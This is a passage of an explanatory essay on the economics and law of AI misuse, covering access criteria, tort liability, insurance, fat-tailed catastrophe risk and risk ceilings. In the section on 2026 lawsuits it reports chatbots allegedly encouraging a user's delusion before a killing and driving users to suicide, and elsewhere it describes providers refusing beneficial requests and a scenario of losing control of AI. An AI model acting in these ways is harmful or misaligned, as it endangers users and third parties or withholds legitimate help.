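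In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not think it right to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its current criteria include the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which someone at OpenAI has to judge. Refused applicants can't find out which check they failed, and support staff can't overturn the decision. OpenAI also sells its own security products, so a rival security company may need a competitor's approval to do its work. The American government has a say too, since Anthropic consulted it when planning to expand access to Mythos 5.

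Shevlane argues that controlled access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because the companies could hand decisions about users to another body or be regulated by governments. An independent verifier could approve a researcher once for every provider, which would have spared the forum poster a second application. It could also hear appeals and publish its error rates. But its mistakes would also apply to every provider, whether it let someone in on a false credential or wrongly refused them.

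## Can liability make developers pay for misuse?

When a developer's checks fail to stop a swindler, the victims bear the loss and the developer keeps the subscription fee. A court could change that by ordering the developer to pay damages under tort law. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, as it would under a Pigouvian tax, but it pays damages only after the harm occurs.

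### A tax collected afterwards

In the earlier example of a hosted model, misuse causes an average of 5 cents of harm per request, and a government must work out that figure to set the right tax. Under liability, the developer pays nothing for most requests and 5,000 dollars for the one in 100,000 that leads to damage. Its expected cost is still 5 cents per request, but the government does not need to know how likely damage is.

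In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that nobody yet knows which steps make AI safe. He thinks the main advantage of liability is that it leaves the search for those steps to the companies that have most of the expertise. He adds that lawsuits suit concentrated harms, such as a car crash, better than pollution that hurts everyone a little. By that reasoning, they would suit the theft of a woman's savings better than a slight increase in everybody's spam.

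How much a developer pays also depends on which liability rule courts apply. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability is closer to a tax, but Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it covers far too much when the harm comes from misuse. A model that teaches programming extremely well will sometimes teach a thief, and he doubts that any court would make the developer repay the thief's victims for that reason alone.

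His deeper objection is that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a user asks for a program that tests a website for weaknesses. On average, answering earns the provider 1 cent, benefits other people by 50 cents, and causes 10 cents of harm through misuse. Answering is worth 41 cents to society, but a strictly liable provider would lose 9 cents, so it would refuse. Under negligence, a court would ask whether answering was reasonable, and because it was, the provider could answer without expecting to pay for the harm.

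Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a provider from refusing, because a provider that receives 100 million dollars a year still loses 9 cents by answering. The subsidy would have to reward that kind of answer specifically, and it is hard to imagine a government keeping a list of such answers up to date.

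Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can also burden the people it is meant to protect. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer must also pay, its insurer covers the same injuries a second time, and customers pay for that through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $3 of injuries per customer but added $5 to the cost of insurance, each customer would be $2 worse off. This argument is strongest where customers and victims are the same people, as with a faulty appliance. But misuse often harms strangers, who gain the protection without paying the higher price, and health insurance doesn't cover money lost to fraud.

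### When the damage exceeds the company

A company can't pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, engage in risky activities too often, and have less reason to buy insurance.

Suppose a developer has assets of 20 billion dollars and a model with a 2 per cent chance of leading to 100 billion dollars of harm. A precaution costing 500 million would cut the chance to 1 per cent and reduce expected harm by 1 billion, so society should want it. But the developer can lose at most 20 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only 200 million, and it doesn't take the precaution.

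Negligence works somewhat better here, because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Taking the precaution therefore removes the whole 2 per cent chance of having to pay.

| Developer's assets | Saved by the precaution under strict liability | Saved by the precaution under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $30 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
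| $60 billion | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

Under negligence, the precaution is worth its cost to a developer with more than 25 billion dollars, whereas under strict liability the developer would need more than 50 billion. Negligence loses this advantage if the court doesn't know the precaution existed or can't tell whether the developer took it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI developers disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish who is liable.

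Real disasters can be larger than the one in the example. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost 125 billion dollars and that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. A few of the largest technology companies might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but none could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

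### The criminal in between

When someone other than the developer misuses a model to do harm, that person is the obvious one to sue, but he may be in hiding or have no money. American courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on people who merely sell dangerous goods. Ramakrishnan cites a leading summary of tort law, according to which the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not their sale. Courts have also ruled that car dealers needn't check whether customers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan still thinks developers should be liable for negligence in some cases of misuse, for example when they hand a very dangerous model to a careless customer or fail to protect the model's weights from thieves.

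A victim also has to prove that the crime would have failed without the model. In an earlier example, a model raised the number of successful crimes per 100 attempts from 10 to 14, so it caused 4 of the 14, but nobody can tell which 4. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. The chance that the model caused any one victim's loss is only 29 per cent, so all 14 victims lose their cases and the developer pays nothing. If the model had raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60 per cent, and the developer would have to pay all 25 victims even though the model added only 15 crimes. A court could avoid both errors by awarding each victim 29 or 60 per cent of her loss, but for most crimes nobody has measured the percentage.

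Like a tax on reported misuse, liability may fall most heavily on the hosted providers that keep records of it. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers investigate and disclose less, at a time when society relies on them to discover most of the risks. He concludes that liability can't replace checks by a government or independent experts before release.

Safety measures can create a similar problem. If a developer builds a filter to block harmful content, every harmful answer that gets through departs from what the developer intended. Under one influential definition in American product law, each one counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for trying to reduce harm.

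Misuse of an open-weight model can involve more parties. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its safeguards, and a swindler uses the altered version to steal 10 million dollars and disappears. A court finds the hobbyist 90 per cent responsible and the developer 10 per cent, but the hobbyist has only 50,000 dollars. If each defendant is liable only for its own share, the victims recover 1.05 million dollars. Many American states instead apply joint and several liability, which lets the victims collect the full 10 million from the developer. The developer can then sue the hobbyist for his 90 per cent, but will recover at most 50,000 dollars.

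The people involved may also live in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, they can sue the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An American harmed by someone using a Chinese model faces the same difficulty with the Chinese developer, and might win in an American court but be unable to collect damages.

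Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI from liability, even though openness may increase misuse. The exemption seems reasonable for a model that adds little harm, but for a dangerous model it would remove one of the few remaining ways to make a developer that gives its weights away pay for misuse.

### Charging for near misses

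Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would have courts award them when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been far worse, so that the developer pays in advance for disasters whose damages it could never afford.

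In the 20-billion-dollar example, the developer cannot pay for 80 billion of the possible harm. At a 2 per cent chance of disaster, it can therefore ignore 1.6 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor incident. If the court adds 8 billion in punitive damages for each minor incident, the developer's expected payments rise by the same 1.6 billion. A precaution that halves both chances then saves the developer 1 billion instead of 200 million, so the developer takes it.

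This works only if near misses are fairly common. With a 5 per cent chance of a minor incident, the award would have to be 32 billion, more than the developer owns.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that enough suitable incidents will occur. He also argues that such awards would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, that courts' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. Weil acknowledges that current law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and limits their ratio to compensation. He replies that large errors in juries' estimates are acceptable as long as they don't lean consistently in one direction. The shortage of incidents is harder to answer for misuse, because when someone tries to grow a virus with a model's help and fails, there is no victim who could sue.

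Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, also propose charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary losses. They study products such as self-driving cars, which can cause everyday accidents and, very rarely, damage too large for anyone to pay for in full. A higher charge for everyday accidents makes companies less eager to give the AI too much control, so it can raise welfare even if it discourages some research. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, they find that a well-designed charge can produce the best outcome when research reduces the AI's risks in general, but not when research targets only the extreme risk. Regulating that risk directly can then work better.

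Their model is about accidents, but the reasoning seems to apply to misuse too. Better identity checks could deter both fraudsters and people planning a biological attack, so a higher charge for fraud would give a developer more reason to introduce these checks. But a filter on questions about viruses doesn't prevent fraud, so even a very high charge for fraud would give the developer no reason to build one.

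### Who would insure a developer?

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance. Suppose the developer must insure the full 100 billion dollars, and the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution. A fair premium is 2 billion without the precaution and 1 billion with it, so the developer spends 500 million to save 1 billion. If the insurer can't see what the developer does, the premium is the same either way, and the developer loses even the 200-million-dollar incentive it had before, which economists call moral hazard.

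Insurers also don't sell policies that large. Weil puts the usual maximum at about $10 billion. Even if the insurer rewarded the precaution in full, a $10 billion policy on top of the developer's own $20 billion would make the precaution worth only $300 million to the developer.

Insurers' record as private regulators is mixed. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that some insurers have funded safety research, enforced safety codes and lobbied for stricter laws, while others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. He expects insurance to reduce harm most when the risk is a catastrophe that hurts outsiders, because companies already have commercial reasons to avoid small faults that annoy their customers.

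Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Ideally, they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and no developer could meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the subject, though he states that the company did not fund the research. Specialised insurers could inspect how a provider of hosted models screens users and responds to misuse, but they have much less to inspect once a developer has published a model's weights.

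### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry already has an arrangement of this kind under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended. Operators of nuclear power plants buy private insurance against accidents. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers together came to about 16 billion dollars in 2024. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to help the remaining victims.

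In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for leading AI developers. They would be strictly liable for catastrophes, victims could sue only them, and the law would cap their total liability. The cap and the limit on who can be sued are meant to keep insurance affordable. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so victims would be better protected than they are now if the cap were well above a developer's assets and the developer had to insure up to it. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above 200 billion dollars would make developers more careful.

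He has some evidence that insurers can improve safety. Their engineers regularly inspect nuclear plants. One mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

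But a reactor stays in one place and needs a licence, while anyone can copy published weights. Limiting lawsuits to the developer also fits misuse poorly, because it would protect a hosting company that noticed a customer preparing a catastrophic attack and did nothing. Finding the money would be hard too, since 200 billion dollars is 20 times the largest policy Weil describes.

### Passing the bill to governments or rivals

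The government could insure losses beyond what private insurance covers. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on its risk. In the example, a fair fee for the 80 billion dollars the developer couldn't pay would be 1.6 billion, or 800 million with the precaution. The precaution would therefore save the developer 800 million in fees on top of the 200 million it already saves, giving it the full 1-billion-dollar incentive. Trout accepts that the fee is a kind of Pigouvian tax. It would also apply to developers that later give their weights away, but not to those that train models in countries without the fee.

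The government would still have to estimate the risk, as it would for any tax. Trout suggests surveying experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10 per cent of the group to call a disaster likely and 25 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. Experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

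Even if the experts surveyed answer honestly, they could all be wrong. The fee might also repeat a mistake that Trout finds in the nuclear programme, which charged plants according to their maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run them more carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, which would have much the same flaw unless the survey also takes precautions into account.

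He would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. A project that received 1 million dollars from each of four developers would end up with 16 million in total, while a project with a single gift of 4 million would receive no extra money.

Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay any damages that the responsible company cannot. Suppose there are five companies, each with 20 billion dollars. If one causes 100 billion of harm, it pays all it has and the others pay 20 billion each. The precaution still saves the first company only 200 million, but it now saves each of the other four 200 million as well. If each of them gave the first company 100 million towards the precaution, taking it would leave all five better off. Friedman hopes that companies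 in this position would inspect one another and share safety tools. Riskier companies would owe more, and a formula would estimate each company's share from figures such as computing power and revenue.

A company might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the company had used up its own money. But the disaster in the example would bankrupt all five companies, including the careful ones. He also suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law, which could help established companies keep newcomers out. The plan would do little about a foreign developer outside the group, which would not have to contribute even if its open model caused the disaster.

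### The law at the end of 2026

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. Most of the early lawsuits he lists concern people whom a chatbot allegedly drove to suicide or other harm. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these in January 2026, but settlements don't set legal precedent.

Two of the suits concern harm to someone other than the user. One, filed against OpenAI in December 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. That is closer to a malfunction than to deliberate misuse. In the other, filed in January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual images of her that she says people made with its chatbot, Grok. Her suit resembles the sexual-image cases discussed earlier. Both suits involve hosted models, so neither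 tests what a developer owes when a criminal uses downloaded weights.

California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This does little for victims of misuse, because a developer can still blame the criminal. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would let people sue developers under rules similar to those for defective products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that a presidential order against burdensome state AI laws does not address this kind of liability, so it is unclear whether the administration would support the bill. The European Union gave its members until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised product liability directive that covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Tran notes that the EU never adopted a separate AI liability directive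 that the European Commission had proposed.

Two proposals for American states would move the law in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any state could adopt, would make leading developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of open weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, although copies can last much longer. Every leading developer that contributed to the model could owe the full amount. The bill's wording might extend this to a company whose model a rival had copied through distillation, unless the company's contribution was too remote.

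Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Strict liability would remove the need to prove it, and the bill would also cover a parent company that manages the developer's work. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer with $20 billion could still pay no more than that in damages.

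The Illinois bill SB 3444, filed in February 2026, would instead protect developers from some claims over disasters of similar size. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could therefore escape liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would also let a developer meet the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules. This protection might encourage developers to publish more, but it would weaken their reason to take precautions that the reports don't cover.

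Tran reports that some insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements, which are fairly easy to measure. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude claims involving generative AI from general business policies. A developer whose policy contains such a clause would have to pay those claims from its own assets, and victims could collect no more than those assets are worth.

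## What if one catastrophe dominates the sum?

A fair insurance premium equals the average loss, and a Pigouvian tax equals the average harm. The calculations so far mostly rely on the assumption that misuse has an average harm and that somebody could estimate it. That is reasonable for ordinary fraud, where no single swindle changes the total much, but less so if one attack could do more damage than all the others combined.

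### How the cap sets the answer

A fat-tailed loss is one whose extreme values are likely enough to dominate its average, or even make it infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Suppose every incident does at least 1 million dollars of damage, and the chance that it does more than x million is

x^(−α),

where the exponent α controls how quickly large losses become rare. At an exponent of 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. A lower exponent makes large losses more common.

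If the exponent α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) million dollars, which is 3 million when α is 1.5 and 11 million when α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because each tenfold range of losses adds at least as much to it as the range before. For example, losses between 1 and 10 billion dollars add at least as much as losses between 100 million and 1 billion.

An analyst might cap losses, because only a finite amount can be destroyed. The next table uses an exponent of 0.8.

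| Largest loss the analyst allows | Average loss per incident |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 million |
| $1 trillion | $75 million |
| $10 trillion | $122 million |
| $100 trillion | $195 million |

Half of all incidents cost less than 2.4 million dollars whichever cap the analyst puts on losses, but the average cost varies twelvefold depending on the cap. The analyst can't tell from past incidents which cap is right, because only about one in 63,000 would reach a trillion dollars.

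The worst loss on record is also a poor guide to the size of the next record loss. At an exponent of 1.5, losses above 100 million dollars average 300 million, and losses above 1 billion average 3 billion. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) contrasts this with the 100-metre sprint, where a new record is usually close to the old one. It also reports that a bell curve fitted to the damage from American hurricanes put the one-in-a-hundred storm at 31.1 billion dollars. Three of the 71 storms up to 2017 did more damage.

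### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman examined how fat tails affect cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain conditions, the expected benefit of protecting the future has no upper limit.

The argument starts from risk aversion. An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often write its value as C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, losing half of their consumption makes someone value an extra dollar four times as much as before, and losing 99 per cent makes them value it 10,000 times as much.

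Next, Weitzman supposes that future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, but that people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none. No finite amount of data can rule out a very wide curve, however unlikely it is. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails.

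Worse disasters are less likely, but the value of an extra dollar in them eventually rises faster than their probability falls. The sum of probability times value over ever worse disasters is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has for a slightly safer future.

Weitzman doesn't take it literally. He sets a floor under consumption, below which civilisation ends, and links the floor to what civilisation is worth. He models that worth on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If civilisation is worth v times a year's consumption per person and η is 2, then the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe with probability p is

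pv/(1 + pv).

| Value of civilisation (v) | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The 83 per cent figure is Weitzman's example. A value of 100 is roughly what studies find for one person's life, and he thinks civilisation is presumably worth much more, but nobody knows how much more. He concludes that the answer depends on a guess about that value, and that analysts who ignore extreme outcomes because the probabilities are small and imprecise are in effect setting those probabilities to zero.

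### What Nordhaus and Pindyck replied

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to letting the value of an extra dollar rise without limit. Suppose we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Weitzman's formula, without the floor, implies that we should pay no matter how small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

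Nordhaus also used data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to measure how quickly falls in output become rarer as they get larger. His estimates of the exponent, including some from a second set of data, ran from about 2.3 to 4.5. Tails that thin give a finite answer when risk aversion is 2, the value Weitzman uses. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, therefore describes the theorem as holding only under limited conditions. But when countries in his data collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, and no such record can include a collapse that happens everywhere at once.

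Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that capping the value of an extra dollar removes the infinity even if the tail is fat. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of future warming, each with about a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees. The table applies his formulas, with the value of an extra dollar in a world without warming set to 1.

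| Warming at which an extra dollar stops gaining value | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15 degrees | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 degrees | 13.0 | 63.1 |

In the first row, the case for action is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution, so knowing only that a risk has a fat tail doesn't settle what to do about it. The last row is absurd as a forecast, but it supports Weitzman. Once the limit is fairly high, where the analyst stops counting hardly matters with a thin tail but still matters with a fat one.

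Pindyck still takes catastrophes seriously despite his result. He writes that we should act if a disaster is reasonably likely and we can do something about it, and that we don't need a theorem about tails to reach that conclusion.

### Does misuse meet the conditions?

Most misuse doesn't dominate the sum, because the losses it causes are limited. A fraudster can't take more than the victims own. A sexual image made without consent can severely harm one person, but it doesn't threaten everyone's livelihood. Weitzman exempts risks that affect only a small part of what a society has, so an average is still a sensible guide for these harms.

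Computer attacks are harder to classify. Many organisations run the same software, so one flaw can cause losses in thousands of places at once. But people can restore data and replace machines, so an attack is unlikely to push a whole society's consumption towards zero. Such attacks probably fit what Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance, where rare events matter a great deal but the best policy converges as the analyst includes rarer ones. Under strong tail dominance, the situation in the dismal theorem, the policy does not converge. Nordhaus gives the example of a rule on how far from a fault line people may build. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes raises the safe distance from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and onwards without limit, there is no best distance.

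An engineered epidemic comes closest to that situation. Conte and Kelly include the spread of infectious disease in their survey of fat-tailed problems, and losses can multiply because each infected person can infect others. Weitzman named pandemics and biotechnology among the few dangers that might compare with climate change. He worried less about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations and the survivors are hard to displace. That reasoning offers little reassurance about a virus designed to do harm.

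There is also no long record to learn from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with advanced AI, the probabilities are unknown and nobody can even list all the events that need one. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. If underwriters gave an event a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and an average cost of 50 billion dollars, the expected loss would be 1 billion dollars a year.

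This would at least make the guesses explicit. But underwriters can price the damage in a scenario more easily than they can estimate its probability, and they would have no past cases to check their estimates against.

Even a catastrophe with a fat tail matters to the decision about a particular model only if that decision changes the risk. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policy. If nothing we do can prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same under every option and don't affect which is best. Likewise, if an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, the risk is the same whether or not the new one is released. But suppose a release adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and brings 5 billion dollars of benefits. Release looks worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars, because the expected harm is 1 billion, but it looks like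 a mistake if the catastrophe would cost 100 trillion, which raises the expected harm to 10 billion.

### Twelve catastrophes and one budget

Misuse of AI is only one of several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one, judged separately, exceeds the cost.

Pindyck's earlier paper gives the simplest reason. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and people would pay 10 per cent of national income to avert any one of them, averting all 12 would take 120 per cent of national income. Each payment also reduces welfare more than the last, because people have less left to live on. With risk aversion at 2, spending the first 10 per cent of income lowers welfare by 0.11 units, the second by 0.14, the third by 0.18 and the fourth by 0.24. If averting each catastrophe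 is worth 0.20 units, society should avert only three, although each of the 12 would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

Pindyck also describes an opposing effect, in which other threats make the future poorer on average, and a further loss hurts a poorer society more. He expects the strain on the budget to outweigh this effect unless there are only a few threats.

A government that applied this to AI would compare limits on models with spending on nuclear security or natural epidemics. Measures that work against several threats would look better than they do in a study of AI alone. Vaccine factories, for example, help against both engineered and natural viruses, whereas filtering a chatbot's answers about viruses does nothing about a natural outbreak.

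### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Two papers by the economist Charles Jones, *The AI Dilemma* (2024) and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says they address how much existential risk to accept for the growth AI brings, and how much to spend to reduce it. Both concern the risk of extinction in general, of which deliberate misuse is only a part.

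A simple calculation shows what the answer to the first question depends on. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends the risk and holds incomes at the level they have reached. At today's income, a year of life is worth six times a person's consumption that year.

| Risk aversion (η) | Best time to stop | Income by then | Chance of extinction |
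|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

With η at 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, so it is worth running the risk for decades. With η at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so people who are already comfortable have little to gain by risking their lives. Economists commonly use both values, but society would accept more than seven times as much risk with η at 1 as with η at 2.

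For the second question, we can use Weitzman's rough figure that a statistical life is worth 100 times a year's consumption per person. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth about one year's consumption, or 5 per cent of consumption every year for 20 years. If the spending removed only half the risk, it would be worth 2.5 per cent a year. A misuse risk a tenth as large would justify a tenth as much spending.

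These calculations count only people alive today. Including future generations would raise the amount worth spending and lower the risk worth accepting. The calculations also avoid the dismal theorem by treating the probability of extinction as known and giving life a finite value, the two things Weitzman thought we knew least about.

### Rules that avoid the average

If the average depends on a guess, a government could use a rule that doesn't require one, such as the ceiling on risk that Gan studies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a limit of 1 per cent per company per month on the chance of an existential catastrophe, with outside assessors judging compliance. The ceiling limits only the probability, so nobody has to decide how much civilisation is worth.

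A limit that sounds strict can still allow a lot of risk. One company at the limit has an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 45 per cent.

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay, since a long delay might let a rival country take the lead. In his main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a developer's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive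 as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

Gan considers a policy of doing safety research first and then repeating the original development path. At the lowest productivity for which this policy can keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and the catastrophe is people losing control of AI rather than misusing it.

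A monthly ceiling suits hosted access better than open weights, because a developer can't reduce next month's risk from a model it has already published. For open weights, a regulator would have to apply the ceiling before publication, to all the harm that copies might ever do. The ceiling removes the need to estimate the size of the loss, but assessors would still have to estimate its very small probability, the other unknown that made the average unreliable.

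Another option is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle already obliges states under international law to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They do not discuss criminals using downloaded models, but publishing weights is also irreversible, so the same reasoning applies. The principle is useful against the claim that governments should wait for proof, but less so for choosing between a two-week delay, a permanent ban and anything in between. Weitzman called his theorem a generalised precautionary principle and asked whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress.

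The strictest rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. It uses no probabilities, so a one-in-a-trillion disaster counts as much as a likely one. The result also depends on which disasters the analyst thinks of.

| | Nothing unusual happens | A terrorist uses the model | An epidemic needs a cure that only wide access would find in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 20 | −1,000 | 20 |
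| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | −1,500 |

An analyst who lists only the first two scenarios will withhold the model, because the worst outcome of withholding is then 0 instead of −1,000. Adding the third scenario reverses the choice. The rule therefore requires analysts to guess which scenarios to list instead of guessing the cap, and Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all.

### Restriction has tails of its own

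The third scenario in the table illustrates a general objection to caution. Weitzman raised it himself when he asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Restricting AI could also cause very large losses, which a rule based only on the dangers of release will leave out.

One such loss is medical progress. Suppose AI could halve everyone's yearly chance of dying, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. People could then expect to live another 200 years instead of 100. Someone who cared only about how long they lived would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange. If they valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before, they would accept about 25 per cent. Being more risk-averse about money would not lower these figures, because the person is trading years of life for years of life. A parent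 who also cared about future descendants would accept much less.

This argument works better against banning AI altogether than against withholding weights. A laboratory can use a hosted model to look for a drug, so keeping the weights private delays a cure only if the provider refuses the laboratory's requests, charges too much or can't serve a country that needs it. The table's loss of 1,500 billion dollars therefore makes sense for a ban, but is probably much too large for hosted access with good screening.

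Concentrated power is a stronger objection to hosted access. If only a few companies or one government control the most capable models, they could use those models against everyone else. Carpenter and colleagues include large-scale surveillance or control by governments and private companies among the harms advanced AI might bring. A government could also use AI to make itself impossible to remove. As with an engineered epidemic, there is no record to learn from, and the harm has no obvious upper limit and may be irreversible.

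Publishing weights offers only partial protection against that outcome. The largest models need dozens of specialised chips, so a government with more computing power would keep much of its advantage over citizens who have the same weights. Publication might still help people check what a model does and build tools that their government doesn't control. A planner who worries about both dangers can restrict only the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with engineering a virus, and leave the rest widely available. Citizens would lose little protection against their government if they couldn't get instructions for making a virus.

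## How have governments valued misuse harms?

A ceiling on risk lets a government act without estimating the average loss from a catastrophe. But when officials regulate roads, medicines and power plants, they normally estimate how many deaths and injuries a regulation would prevent, put a monetary value on them and compare the total with the regulation's cost. American officials have assessed open-weight models several times since 2024, but they have mostly weighed the harms and benefits qualitatively.

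### What is a prevented death worth?

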